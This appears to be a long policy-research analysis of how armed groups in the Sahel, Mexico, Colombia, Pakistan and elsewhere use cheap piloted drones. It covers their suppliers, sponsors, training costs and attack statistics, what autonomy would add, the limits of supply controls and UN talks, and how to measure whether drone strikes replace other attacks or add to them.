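Small armed groups can now watch an enemy position from the air, drop explosives on it, or fly an explosive drone into a vehicle from several kilometers away. People steer nearly all of these drones, so the attacks are evidence about the effects of low cost and distance rather than autonomy. We can assess what autonomy would add by asking which of the groups' difficulties software would remove.

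### How armed drones spread

Hezbollah and Hamas flew drones early, with Iran's help. Hezbollah sent one over northern Israel in 2004, and in 2006 it tried to use one as a guided bomb, which Israel shot down. The Islamic State was the first group to arm commercial drones on a large scale, and it had no state behind it. *On the Horizon*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, attributes the group's success between 2014 and 2018 partly to the good, affordable drones then on sale and partly to organization. One committee ran the program and standardized the munitions. The group used legitimate businesses as fronts to buy parts, and it held enough territory to practice without much interference.

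Other groups copied these methods after 2018 but added little to them for several years. In Africa, they used drones mainly to scout and film propaganda. The first documented drone strike by an armed group in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, came in September 2023. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate there, dropped two explosives on a rival militia in central Mali, but neither went off, according to Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*.

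Less than three years later, four groups were flying armed drones across Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger and Nigeria, according to *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026). JNIM carries out drone attacks most often. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg-led separatist group in northern Mali, is the most skilled. In March 2026 it sent about 25 drones against an army camp at Gao airport. In Nigeria, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) began armed drone strikes in December 2024.

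Sources differ on when the Islamic State's branch in the Sahel started using drones. *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) describes the group using one-way attack drones in a May 2025 assault that killed 64 soldiers in Niger. Lyammouri and Milnes date its first confirmed use to January 2026, when it attacked the main air base in Niger's capital. Even for that attack, sources disagree about whether the drones struck anything or were used only for surveillance. People can easily describe an assault by gunmen as a "drone attack" because it included a drone.

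Armed groups far from Africa have used similar drones. The Jalisco New Generation Cartel has dropped explosives on rivals, soldiers and villages in western Mexico since about 2020. In Colombia, factions that broke away from the FARC rebels have bombed police and army posts, and in August 2025 a drone attack brought down a police helicopter and killed at least 12 officers. The Pakistani Taliban and allied groups have dropped explosives on police stations in northwestern Pakistan. In Brazil, the gang Comando Vermelho used a commercial drone to bomb a rival gang, according to aerospace.sg's *Jul 2026 global incident summary* (2026).

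Some groups that can get drones don't use them as weapons. Al-Shabaab in Somalia filmed and coordinated an assault with a drone in January 2020, and it has since recruited engineers and experimented with 3D printing. Yet as of October 2025, Dass knew of no armed drone attack by the group. He expects one eventually, because most groups scout with drones before they bomb with them.

### Prices, suppliers and sponsors

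The drones these groups fly into targets cost a few hundred dollars each. A Bayraktar TB2, the Turkish combat drone that many African governments have bought, costs about $5 million. The long-range Shahed costs roughly $50,000 to build, according to an estimate in Delina Goxho's policy brief for the Egmont Institute (2026).

The low price of drones may matter less to a rich group than it seems. The UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) mentions reports that JNIM received a single ransom of around $50 million. At $500 each, that would pay for 100,000 drones, far more than the group appears to have used. Something other than price must therefore be limiting JNIM, such as the difficulty of getting drones across the desert or training people to fly them. Low prices probably make more difference to a street gang or a person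 acting alone.

The groups differ in how much outside help they get. The table combines accounts from Dass, Goxho, Corey-Boulet and colleagues, and *On the Horizon*.

| Group | Source of drones | Outside help |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, 2014–2018 | Commercial models, bought partly through front companies | No state sponsor |
| JNIM | Commercial models, probably smuggled | Possibly an FLA drone specialist who changed sides in 2024 |
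| ISWAP | Commercial models, imported parts and drones captured from armies | 13 Islamic State trainers from the Middle East |
| FLA | Commercial models, including a larger Chinese-made surveillance drone | Ukrainian training |
| Rapid Support Forces, Sudan | Chinese-made attack drones | Allegedly the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming them |
| Hezbollah | Iranian designs | Iran |

The FLA is the hardest to classify. Its spokesman told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians gave its members a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023, but the group denies that Ukrainians took part directly in its operations. CNN reported in September 2026 that about fifteen Ukrainian drone specialists were working with the FLA in northern Mali. allAfrica's *Who Wins From Ukraine's Drones in Mali?* (2026) says one of them told CNN that he coordinated rebel operations remotely. Ukraine's foreign ministry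 denies that the country supports illegal armed groups in the Sahel. If CNN is right, the FLA's successes are poor evidence of what a small group can do by itself.

JNIM is a better test, and it has progressed less. Lyammouri and Milnes find that it carries out the most strikes in the region but showed no new capability in the year before July 2026. Still, a group without a sponsor can learn a lot from the internet and its allies. Don Rassler of the Combating Terrorism Center describes African groups' drone work as "mostly homegrown" in ADF's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026). The political scientist Kerry Chávez says in ISS Today's *Drones as weapons* that ties to other armed groups are the strongest predictor of whether a group starts a drone program.

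### Pilots and radio links

Pilots need a lot of practice before they can fly a fast drone into a target by watching its camera feed. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate how much by working backward from attacks, using Ukrainian training data adjusted for conditions such as heat, dust and a shortage of simulators. JNIM's failed attack of 2023 probably took about three months to prepare. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the Gao attack, in which 18 pilots flew 25 drones, required 8,600 hours of training, about 180 practice drones and a wider team of roughly 54 people.

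That is nearly 480 hours and ten practice drones per pilot. At $500 apiece, the practice drones would have cost $90,000, compared with $12,500 for the drones used in the attack. These figures come from a model, and nobody has seen the FLA's accounts. But even if the estimates are far too high, the price of a drone is a poor guide to the cost of an attack.

Autonomy would probably help most with training. If software flew the last stretch to the target, a pilot would need less skill and would crash fewer drones while learning. If this halved the number of practice drones needed for an attack like the one at Gao, the group would save 90 drones, enough for three more attacks of the same size. This matters because Lyammouri and Milnes think a shortage of drones limits the damage these groups do more than a lack of skill does. They suggest that JNIM prefers to drop explosives because a drone that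 drops its load can fly again.

The FLA may already use some software of this kind. Lyammouri and Milnes describe footage of a target that tries to reach shelter after one strike, while the group's operators shift "the lock" and hit it a second time. They take this as a sign of skill, but a lock can also mean software that follows a target the pilot has chosen, which would be assisted final guidance.

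An autonomous weapon needs no radio link that a defender could jam, but a group can also avoid jamming with a piloted drone. In July 2025, the FLA began using drones that trail a thin optical fiber, according to Counter Extremism Project's *Sahel Monitoring July 2025* (2025). The pilot's commands travel along the fiber, so jamming doesn't affect them. Autonomy therefore adds less protection against jamming than it would have a few years ago, although a fiber can snag or break and limits how far the drone can fly.

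### Explosives, intelligence and organization

A small drone can carry only a small load, whether a person or software steers it. Abdi Guled, an analyst whom Dass interviewed, thinks that small payloads and poor-quality weapons still limit African groups to frequent, cheap attacks that disrupt armies and hurt morale. After the attack at Gao, satellite images showed no major damage to the airport, partly because a Russian air-defense system reportedly shot down 12 drones. Improvised explosives can also fail. In an FLA attack near Aguelhok in April 2026, two drones reached the target but only one exploded. Better guidance would let a group place a small charge where it does more damage, but it wouldn't make the charge larger or more reliable.

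Attackers also have to know where their targets are. This is easy when the target is a base, and 69 percent of the 245 incidents that Lyammouri and Milnes studied involved fixed installations. People and vehicles move, so someone has to watch them or hear from an informant. An autonomous weapon could search an area for a type of vehicle, which would let a group attack with vaguer information than a pilot needs. Someone still has to choose the area and the time. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir 2026) describes a test in which a Swedish drone chose what to bomb but relied on a map that a person had drawn.

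Autonomy would help least with organization. A group still needs buyers, smugglers, mechanics and people who handle explosives, even if software replaces the pilot. Groups also combine drones with ordinary fighters. *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (Noude, 2026) describes a JNIM ambush near Niono, Mali, on 28 September 2026 that began with drone strikes, followed by a ground attack. The fighters on the ground could still be killed, so the danger to the attackers (r in the decision rule) stayed well above zero.

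These ground forces often do most of the damage. Lyammouri and Milnes simulated combined assaults on bases and found that giving soldiers portable defenses raised the share of drones they stopped from 10 to 29 percent. Casualties barely fell, because the ground force completed the attack anyway. If the simulation is realistic, replacing drone pilots with software would change such assaults only a little, but it would make more difference to a group that wants to attack without sending anyone.

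### Has an armed group used an autonomous weapon?

As of late 2026, nobody has publicly documented an attack in which a non-state group's drone selected its own target.

*Drone Terror Rising*, an article in a magazine published by US Africa Command, states that terrorist groups have recently attacked with AI-powered drones that find and strike targets without a human operator. It names no group, place or date for these attacks. It also describes fiber-optic drones as untried in the Sahel, ten months after the FLA began using them there, so it is not a reliable source on the region's technology.

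Goxho writes that "offline AI tools" help ISWAP's drones evade detection and jamming. Rida Lyammouri makes the same claim in an Al Jazeera report, which Dutch Caribbean News reprinted as *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* A drone can avoid jamming without choosing its own target. Lyammouri later analyzed six milestone attacks with Niccola Milnes, and they report no drone that chose its own target. They call the Gao attack a "swarm" but say it doesn't meet NATO's definition, which requires the aircraft to be autonomous and to communicate with each other in flight.

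The UN's sanctions monitors, who considered information up to mid-December 2025, found that terrorist groups were getting better at using AI, "primarily in propaganda," but did not regard this as a step change in capability. A group with an autonomous weapon would have good reason to boast about it, so the lack of such boasts is mild evidence that none has used one. But drone wreckage rarely shows whether a person or a program chose the target, so a case could have gone unnoticed.

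The best-known possible case of an autonomous drone attack on people comes from Libya. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported on the fighting around Tripoli a year earlier, when forces allied with the recognized government pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys. It added that these systems were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. Many newspapers concluded that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time.

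The panel's wording doesn't establish that. It describes what the Kargu-2 could do, but not which mode the operators used or whether the drone killed anyone in particular. The phrase "remotely engaged" suggests a person was in control. The manufacturer's chief executive later said the drone can't select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button, but the company had advertised its autonomous features and had an obvious interest in denying the story. An autonomous attack is possible but unproven. Even if it happened, the drone came from Turkey and was used on the side of a recognized government, so we would learn little from the case about what a small group can do by itself.

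### Rebels and governments

T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine officer, argues in a paper for the Hoover Institution that cheap autonomy will help insurgents and terrorists, even though governments can usually afford more and better drones. American forces arrive in large aircraft, live on bases that anyone can find on an online map, and travel in distinctive vehicles. Insurgents only have to keep inflicting losses until the foreign government gives up, and can do so without taking ground. Western states are still debating whether a person must be able to call off an autonomous drone, but Hammes expects insurgents to launch theirs with no further control, which leaves no command signal to jam.

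Hammes himself gives a reason to expect this to happen slowly. In the 1980s he worked with ten insurgent groups, and all of them refused the advanced technology the United States urged them to use, because they would not risk their lives on equipment they didn't trust. Commercial drones first flew in the late 1990s but reached insurgents only in 2014, once they were common in civilian life. If autonomy follows the same path, groups will get it from consumer products. By January 2019, firms were already selling nine drone models that could follow and film an athlete. But these drones follow someone their owner has picked out, so they are closer to assisted final guidance than to autonomous weapons.

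Hammes also thinks the United States has lost to insurgents because of poor strategy rather than poor tactics. On that view, a better weapon may help insurgents win more fights without changing who wins the war.

Governments have also struggled to win with drones. Kurtz, Lacher and Tull (2025) studied large combat drones in Mali, Chad and Sudan for the German research institute SWP. In *The Myth of the Gamechanger*, they argue that such drones give a clear strategic advantage only if the enemy has no comparable drones or defenses, fights in the open, and has nowhere to hide. These conditions rarely occur together. Mali's army received its first TB2 drones in late 2022 and more than doubled its drone strikes within a year, from 21 to 48. After two years it had reported killing only one important leader with them. An estimated 60 percent of the casualties were civilians, and French officers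 who had fought the same groups said that civilian deaths helped the jihadists recruit.

Brendon Cannon, who studies African security at Khalifa University, also finds in allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing* that large drones are good at hitting convoys and small groups but rarely change the course of a war. He attributes this to the vast size of African battlefields and the drones' need for skilled crews, fuel and communication masts. Insurgents also adapt. ADF's *Irregular Tech* (2025) reports that fighters in the Sahel told *Le Monde* they had learned to recognize the sound of drones, hide from them and avoid gathering.

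These studies contradict Hammes less than they seem to. Kurtz and colleagues deliberately leave open whether small drones help the weaker side, and Cannon expects governments to lose some of their advantage as armed groups get drones of their own. His prediction held in Mali in April 2026, when the FLA and JNIM jointly seized parts of Kidal, a northern town, struck the ground station from which the army controlled its TB2s, and for a time held a station they had captured intact. Corey-Boulet and colleagues conclude that cheap drones have ended governments' air superiority in the region.

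But drones were only a small part of that offensive. The FLA's footage from Kidal shows four drone strikes, and Lyammouri and Milnes attribute the low number to shortages of operators and equipment. The government's side also regained some of its ability to strike. *Russia's Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase* (Lewis, 2026) reports that, by November, air and drone strikes in Mali had more than doubled since April and recorded deaths from them had risen by nearly 150 percent. The insurgents' drones have made soldiers less safe but have not stopped the army and its Russian partners from bombing.

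Nobody can yet test whether autonomy would favor either side in this contest. *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?*, an article in the *Georgetown Security Studies Review*, lists what analysts need to know before they claim that it would.

- **Returns to scale.** If the tenth drone adds much less than the first, a government that buys ten times as many doesn't get ten times the benefit, which helps the poorer side. This seems likely when insurgents need only one spectacular hit, and less likely in a long war of attrition.
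- **Reliability.** Governments have better combat data for training software, but insurgents may tolerate more mistakes, as Fishman also argues. Software can also recognize a tank more easily than a guerrilla dressed as a farmer.
- **Surveillance.** Errors matter less when a drone only watches. Cheap autonomous surveillance could help governments more, because insurgents depend on hiding and on smuggling.
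- **Components.** A group that can buy a few drones may not be able to get thousands of good ones without giving itself away.
- **Countermeasures.** Late in the 19th century, some naval thinkers expected cheap torpedo boats to doom large warships, but navies responded with nets, faster guns and destroyers. If the best defenses against drones are large and conspicuous, insurgents won't be able to use them.

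The clearest evidence from the Sahel concerns components, and it suggests that governments have the advantage there. Lyammouri and Milnes note that Ukraine made an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024, and that no group in the Sahel can approach that number without an industry or a state sponsor. Reliability may favor insurgents, because many of their targets are bases and military vehicles. Autonomy could plausibly make it easier for weak groups to harass governments, while governments get better at finding anyone who gathers in large numbers. That would encourage small, scattered attacks more than conquest.

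### What supply controls can reach

Nigeria tightly controls imports of commercial drones and bans flying them without permission. Jihadists still get them through smuggling networks, a researcher told the BBC in *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa*. Even perfect border controls wouldn't stop a group from capturing an army's drones. Parts are even harder to control because most also have civilian uses. ISWAP imports spare parts commercially and assembles them itself, according to Goxho.

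International rules mostly concern larger weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among 35 countries, is strictest about drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. China, which makes most of the world's small drones, has restricted exports of some models and parts since 2023, but farmers and film crews can still buy capable ones. The Berlin Memorandum makes nonbinding recommendations on terrorists' use of drones. Karen Allen (2025), of the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, suggests the illicit trade in drone parts deserves more study.

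Controls can still limit the scale of attacks. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the attack at Gao required about 205 drones, including those used for practice. If customs officers seized half of a group's shipments, such an attack might take twice as long to prepare, but a person who needed only one drone would probably still get it. Large shipments are also easier to find. In September 2024, authorities in Somalia's Puntland region arrested seven men who were smuggling modified drones that had probably come from Yemen's Houthis.

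Governments have more control over help from other states, because trainers, long-range drones and large stocks usually come from a government or an organized group that other governments can pressure. The UN requires its members to prevent JNIM and ISWAP from getting weapons and technical training. But Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates both deny the accusations against them, and sponsors rarely stop helping a useful ally just because their support has been discovered.

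Software is the hardest to control, because people can copy it and send it across a border in seconds. Supply controls therefore limit access to drones more than access to autonomy. If software lets groups train with fewer drones, it will also make controls on drones less effective.

### What the UN talks can reach

The UN talks on autonomous weapons had produced no treaty by November 2026, when governments agreed to continue them. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and work by consensus, so one country can block an agreement.

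A treaty based on the expert group's characterization would also cover almost none of the weapons in this record. It would not cover a drone that a JNIM pilot flies into a truck, and it probably would not cover one that flies itself the last few hundred meters toward a truck the pilot has chosen. Armed groups can't join such a treaty, and a group that already bombs markets is unlikely to obey one voluntarily.

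The talks could still affect what armed groups get from states. Governments could agree not to give autonomous weapons to allied armed groups, to guard their stocks, and to make it a crime for citizens to supply such weapons. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines is a partly encouraging precedent. It helped end nearly all legal trade in those mines, and dozens of armed groups later pledged not to use them, although others kept making their own. A group might have to make very little to get an autonomous weapon, since it could add the software to a drone it already owns.

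## Have armed groups with drones attacked more often?

Armed groups attack with drones far more often than they did ten years ago. It is much harder to tell whether they attack more often overall, because some drone strikes replace shootings, mortar fire and roadside bombs. People steered nearly all of these drones, so the counts are evidence about the effects of low cost and distance, usually combined, and reveal little about the effect of autonomy.

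### How many drone attacks?

*Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) provides one of the longest records, with 1,122 armed drone attacks by non-state groups from 2006 through 2023. The count draws on news alerts, conflict databases and social media, and it includes drones that the defenders stopped. More than 91 percent of the attacks took place in the Middle East and North Africa. The Houthis of Yemen carried out 431 and the Islamic State 257, together 61 percent of the total. The number of attacks per year rose to a high in 2017, almost entirely because of the Islamic State's defense of Mosul and Raqqa, then fell, and exceeded that high only in 2023.

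ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) is a nonprofit that records political violence around the world. Its *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) reports that 469 non-state groups had attacked with drones at least once in five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict* reports 91 groups in 2023, up from six in 2018. ACLED's figure covers five years and the figure of 91 covers one, but both also depend on what counts as a group. Myanmar's resistance, for example, includes many local militias, and dozens of them could learn to use drones from the same few people.

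JNIM carried out 187 drone attacks in West Africa from 2023 to mid-November 2026, according to ACLED data that Corey-Boulet and colleagues obtained. The total is 235 with attacks by the separatist FLA and its predecessors. An earlier ACLED count, reported in Channel Africa's *Jihadist groups expand drone warfare across West Africa*, included at least 69 by JNIM. ADF Magazine reports that insurgents carried out nearly 60 drone attacks across Africa in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024. If these counts use similar definitions, more than half of JNIM's 187 attacks must have taken place in 2026.

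In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian (2026). The defense ministry counted none, 61 and 333 in the same years. Both counts rose steeply, though the ministry's 2025 figure is more than twice ACLED's. The attacks took place in 12 municipalities in 2024 and 41 in 2025. ACLED's count per affected municipality rose only from 3.2 to 3.6, so most of the growth came from drones reaching new places.

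Mohanty (2026) counts 60 quadcopter attacks in Pakistan from January to 12 July 2026. They killed 36 people and injured 178. Police in the northwestern province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa claim to have thwarted 341 attacks in early 2026. The police have a reason to exaggerate, but if their figure is even roughly right, lists of attacks leave out most attempts.

Counts of all drone strikes are a poor guide to how often small groups attack, because states carry out so many of the strikes. Nate Allen (2025), in *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts*, reports 484 strikes in 13 African countries in 2024, of which 264 were in Sudan. Sudan's army had carried out more than 90 percent of the strikes recorded there since the war began. If that share held in 2024, the army carried out about half of the continent's strikes that year.

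Drone attacks also seem to be a small part of most groups' violence. ACLED counted 15 uses of attack drones by ISWAP in about two years, while ADF describes the group attacking Nigerian forces in four places at once in late October 2025. Published counts seldom compare a group's drone attacks with its other attacks, so we can't calculate the share reliably.

Vision of Humanity puts drones' share of battle deaths in 2023, across all users, at just under 2 percent. That is probably too low, since observers often can't tell which weapon killed someone at a front line. Allen cites an estimate that drones caused 70 percent of battlefield deaths and injuries in Ukraine a year later. Recorded strikes rose almost twelvefold, from 421 in 2018 to 4,957 in 2023, but deaths rose by only 168 percent, to just over 3,000. The average strike killed about 2.7 people in 2018 and 0.6 in 2023. Smaller drones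 are a likely reason for the drop.

### Soldiers or civilians?

Most groups aim their drones mainly at soldiers, police and armed rivals. Haugstvedt classed 50.5 percent of targets as military, down from 57 percent in a version of the dataset published in 2020. Most of the drop came from a rise in attacks with an unknown target, from 16.8 to 24.6 percent. The target is usually unknown because defenders brought the drone down on the way. Among attacks with a known target, the military share only fell from 69 to 67 percent, so there is little sign of a shift toward civilians. The true military share may be higher, since a drone that runs into air defenses was often heading for something the army protects.

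Haugstvedt also reports that 57.8 percent of attacks were against "hard" targets, but not all of these were military. He counts many civilian airports, ships and refineries as hard because they are better protected than a market and unprepared crowds are less likely to gather there.

The Houthis are the main exception. War on the Rocks counts 115 Houthi drone attacks between April 2018 and October 2019, 62 of them against civilian airports or critical infrastructure and 27 against military bases or troops. In Haugstvedt's data, the Houthis made all the attacks on merchant ships. They also had long-range, military-grade drones, which few other groups have.

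The preference for military targets fits the decision rule. A group that wants to kill people in a market can already do so easily with gunmen or a hidden bomb. Gunmen who approach an army post are likely to be shot, so a drone improves the chance of success much more there. The security analyst Audu Bulama Bukarti told the BBC that drones let militants strike military targets that used to be harder to reach. If he is right, at least some of these strikes are additional attacks rather than substitutes for other attacks.

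The typical attack kills few people. Haugstvedt found death tolls for 623 attacks, which killed 494 people, an average of 0.79 per attack. At least 200 of those people died in two attacks in which the attackers also used missiles. Without those two attacks, the average falls to 0.47.

Drones aimed at soldiers also kill civilians. On 2 July 2026, militants sent a quadcopter against a security post in Pakistan's Bajaur district, but it crashed into a house and killed three civilians, two of them children. Mohanty lists one soldier and at least eight civilians killed by drones in the first 12 days of that month. Pakistan's security forces also use quadcopters and have caused civilian casualties, so it can be hard to tell whose drone hit a house.

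The choice of database also affects the findings. The Global Terrorism Trends and Analysis Center mostly counts violence against non-combatants, so a researcher who used only its data would miss most attacks on soldiers and could conclude, for that reason alone, that groups use drones mainly against civilians.

The worst figures for civilians include attacks by both armed groups and states. The UN's humanitarian office attributes 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in the first four months of 2026 to armed drones, according to allAfrica (2026), but both the army and its paramilitary enemy fly them. Lowy Institute's *Drones are breaking the deal that once kept aid workers safe* reports that drone incidents affecting aid operations rose by 150 percent in 2025 and contributed to the deaths of at least 159 aid workers. We can't treat those 159 as victims of small groups, because 186 of the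 350 aid workers killed that year by violence of any kind died in Gaza, where Israel's military flies nearly all the armed drones.

### New attacks and replaced attacks

Suppose a group made 100 ground attacks a year. After it gets drones, it makes 70 ground attacks and 40 drone attacks a year. Its total has risen by only 10, and up to 30 of the drone attacks may have replaced ground attacks.

Even this assumes that the group would have made another 100 attacks without drones. The effect of the drones is really

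effect = attacks made with drones available − attacks the group would have made without them

and nobody can observe the last number. It could have gone down because the army killed many of the group's fighters, or up because the war was spreading.

| Attacks the group would have made without drones | Attacks it made | Effect of drones |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 110 | 40 more |
| 100 | 110 | 10 more |
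| 130 | 110 | 20 fewer |

Attacks that combine drones and gunmen, like the JNIM ambush near Niono that Noude describes, can also be counted twice. If 15 of the example group's 40 drone attacks were part of its 70 ground attacks, the group made 95 separate attacks, not 110. That is fewer than it made before it had drones, though some of them may have been deadlier.

### Before and after

The Islamic State made most of its drone attacks while it was losing its cities. Haugstvedt found that the group's total number of drone attacks hardly changed between the 2020 dataset and the 2024 update, even though good commercial drones remained on sale and other groups were starting to use them. Access to drones was not enough to keep the attacks going, which seem to have also depended on having a front line to defend and a place to prepare.

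*How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) contrasts the Congolese rebel group M23's failed insurgency of 2012 and 2013, which had no air support, with its recent offensive, in which Rwandan drones helped it capture the cities of Goma and Bukavu. But M23 had also taken Goma in November 2012, without drones, and held it for over a week. In the later war, thousands of Rwandan troops also helped the group. The case shows that a state can strengthen an armed group, but the drones' contribution is hard to separate from that of the troops.

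Schwartz and colleagues make the best general argument that drones increase violence. A would-be rebel group needs a motive and enough strength to stand a chance, and cheap drones could give more groups that strength. They also expect drones to prolong civil wars, because troops under constant watch can't advance and neither side can win quickly. If so, drones could increase the total number of attacks without making any group attack more often. A war with 50 attacks a year would have 300 attacks instead of 200 if it lasted six years instead of four. Schwartz and colleagues support these claims with examples rather than a statistical test, and they acknowledge that governments can use drones to detect rebellions early.

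In *The empirical determinants of violent nonstate actor drone adoption*, Kerry Chávez and Ori Swed studied 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019 and found that those that attacked more intensively were more likely to adopt drones. Groups with drones would therefore attack more than others even if drones had no effect, so a higher rate of attacks among them is not enough to show that drones increase violence.

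Researchers can partly solve this by comparing how each group's attacks change over time. Suppose a group with drones goes from 200 attacks a year to 230, while a group without them goes from 50 to 60. The group with drones had the larger increase, by 20 attacks. But its attacks grew by 15 percent and the other group's by 20 percent, so in relative terms drones seem to have slowed the growth in violence. Researchers have to choose between these measures based on how violence would normally grow in groups of different sizes.

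Al-Shabaab in Somalia is close to a useful comparison because Dass knew of no armed drone attack by the group as of October 2025. ACLED reports that activity by Islamist groups outside the Islamic State grew by 20 percent in 2025, and it names al-Shabaab, JNIM and the Pakistani Taliban as having had considerable success. JNIM and the Pakistani Taliban attacked with drones that year. A jihadist group can evidently gain ground without armed drones, but a comparison of three groups in three different wars can't show whether drones helped.

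Worldwide totals don't show whether armed groups with drones have attacked more often. ACLED recorded more than 185,000 violent events in 2025, about as many as in 2024, while dozens more groups began to use drones. The 2025 total was nearly double that of 2021. Government forces took part in 74 percent of the events in 2025, so even a large change in how often small groups attack could have little effect on the total.

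### Escalating wars, sponsors and cameras

Groups often get drones when fighting is already escalating. HIIK (2026), a German institute that grades conflicts by intensity, reclassified the conflict between Pakistan and Islamist militants as a full war in 2025, shortly before the surge in quadcopter attacks. In Colombia, peace talks with the largest rebel group collapsed in January 2025 after its fighters attacked rivals near the Venezuelan border. An increase in drone attacks that year could therefore have resulted from more fighting, contributed to it, or both.

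In the borderlands of Benin, Niger and Nigeria, violent incidents linked to JNIM and the Islamic State's Sahel branch rose by 86 percent in 2025 and deaths by 262 percent, according to ACLED figures in The Guardian Nigeria's *Terrorist attacks on Nigeria, Benin, Niger borders rose by 262% in 2025*. (The headline mistakenly applies the increase in deaths to attacks.) The few dozen drone attacks recorded in all of Africa that year can't by themselves explain an increase that large.

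Sponsorship also makes it hard to isolate the effect of drones, because a government that sends drones or instructors usually sends other help too. In Haugstvedt's data, groups with ties to Iran carried out 53.9 percent of all drone attacks. Iran also gave many of them rockets, money and training, so their total number of attacks could have risen even without drones.

Reporting may exaggerate an increase in attacks because groups film their drone strikes and publish the best footage, while a shooting on a remote road may leave no record. Suppose observers learn of half of all ground attacks and 90 percent of drone attacks. Before the example group has drones, observers record 50 of its 100 attacks. Afterwards, they record 35 of its 70 ground attacks and 36 of its 40 drone attacks, or 71 of 110 in total. Recorded attacks rise by 42 percent, while actual attacks rise by 10 percent.

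Other reporting errors make the count too low. Haugstvedt lists only 22 attacks in Mexico, far fewer than Mexican officials report, because he required a verifiable date, place and target. Groups also have little reason to publicize a drone that crashed.

Publicity can also cause attacks. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, finds that jihadists in Africa use drones for propaganda as well as for scouting and bombing. A video of a burning truck may bring in recruits and money even if the strike had little military value. In the decision rule, these gains add to B, the benefit of an attack, so a group might carry out some strikes mainly for the video. Those strikes would add to the actual number of attacks, not just to the number recorded because cameras make attacks easier to count.

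### Do states with drones use force more often?

Researchers have better records for states than for armed groups, but the results are not very conclusive. Hung (2024) tested whether militarily weak states got into more or fewer international crises once they had armed drones. The study, a Duke University master's thesis titled *The Small-State Drone Advantage*, uses yearly data on pairs of states from 2000 to 2020. It counts anything from a threat or a show of force to open fighting as a crisis.

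Drones made no statistically significant difference to the chance of a crisis between two states. In the fuller model, each step up in drone possession within a pair of states was associated with a 0.9 percentage point higher chance of a crisis (standard error 2.3 points). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3.6 points lower to 5.4 points higher. Pairs without drones had only about a 4 percent chance of a crisis in any year, so the result is compatible with drones more than doubling the risk or nearly eliminating it. A simpler comparison, without controls for wealth, military strength and alliances, has a narrower range but still allows for an increase of about half.

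Two features of the data weaken the test further. Hung counted a state as having drones only from the year it first used one in a conflict, so a state that bought drones and stayed at peace appears to have none. This tends to make drones look linked to conflict. The alliance data end in 2012, so the fuller model probably leaves out most of the years in which drones spread to weaker states. Hung also suggests that the test may show no clear effect because drones embolden some states and deter the enemies of others.

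The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg thinks drones may make leaders more willing to launch small operations, because no crew is at risk. In *Wargame of Drones*, he also argues that states respond more mildly to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. If he is right on both points, states with drones could use force more often without getting into more of the crises that Hung counted.

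*Do armed drones counter terrorism or are they counterproductive?* compares terrorism in 18 countries before and after they acquired armed drones. A summary from the MIT Center for International Studies concludes that the benefits for counterterrorism probably outweigh the drawbacks. The study measures attacks on these countries rather than their own use of force, but it suggests that research on armed groups could miss the effect of the groups' drones. If a government and an armed group fighting it get drones at about the same time, the government's drones may suppress attacks while the group's drones enable them, and the total could stay flat.

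Results for states may not carry over to small groups for several reasons. A state with drones usually has jets and missiles too, so its drones may mostly replace other aircraft, whereas many armed groups had no aircraft before. States have also mostly used armed drones for surveillance and targeted strikes where nobody could shoot them down, according to *Armed UAV in conflict escalation and inter-state crisis* (2023), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Most armed groups in these counts target soldiers, who may be able to shoot back at the drone. Finally, Hung studied whether states enter a crisis, while most groups with drones are already at war and only have to decide whether to attack again.

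### What data would settle the question?

Researchers would need a monthly record of every attack by each group, including failed attempts, that lists the weapons used and counts an attack combining several weapons only once. They would also need to know when each group acquired drones, which may be months before it first used one. Chávez and Swed have built a dataset on how armed groups adopt new technology, which is listed on Swed's project page, *Violent Non-State Actors Usage of Drone Technology* (2019). Combining it with records of all attacks would be a good start.

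Data from one group would not be enough to detect the net addition of 10 attacks in the earlier example. If attacks happen at random and independently, a group that averages 100 a year will often make 90 or 110 by chance. With 30 such groups, the same effect would raise the total from 3,000 to 3,300, while chance would typically change the total by only about 80 from one year to the next. Real attacks come in waves, so researchers would probably need more groups or more years than this.

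An interruption in the supply of drones would show better than their arrival whether drone strikes replace ground attacks or add to them. Suppose customs officers break up the network that supplies one group while a similar group nearby keeps its supplier. If the first group's ground attacks rise enough to make up for the lost drone strikes, the strikes had mostly been replacing ground attacks. If its total attacks fall by about the number of drone strikes it used to make, the strikes had mostly been adding to them. The officers would have to break up the network for reasons unrelated to the fighting, since police may look hardest for drones when a group is becoming more active.

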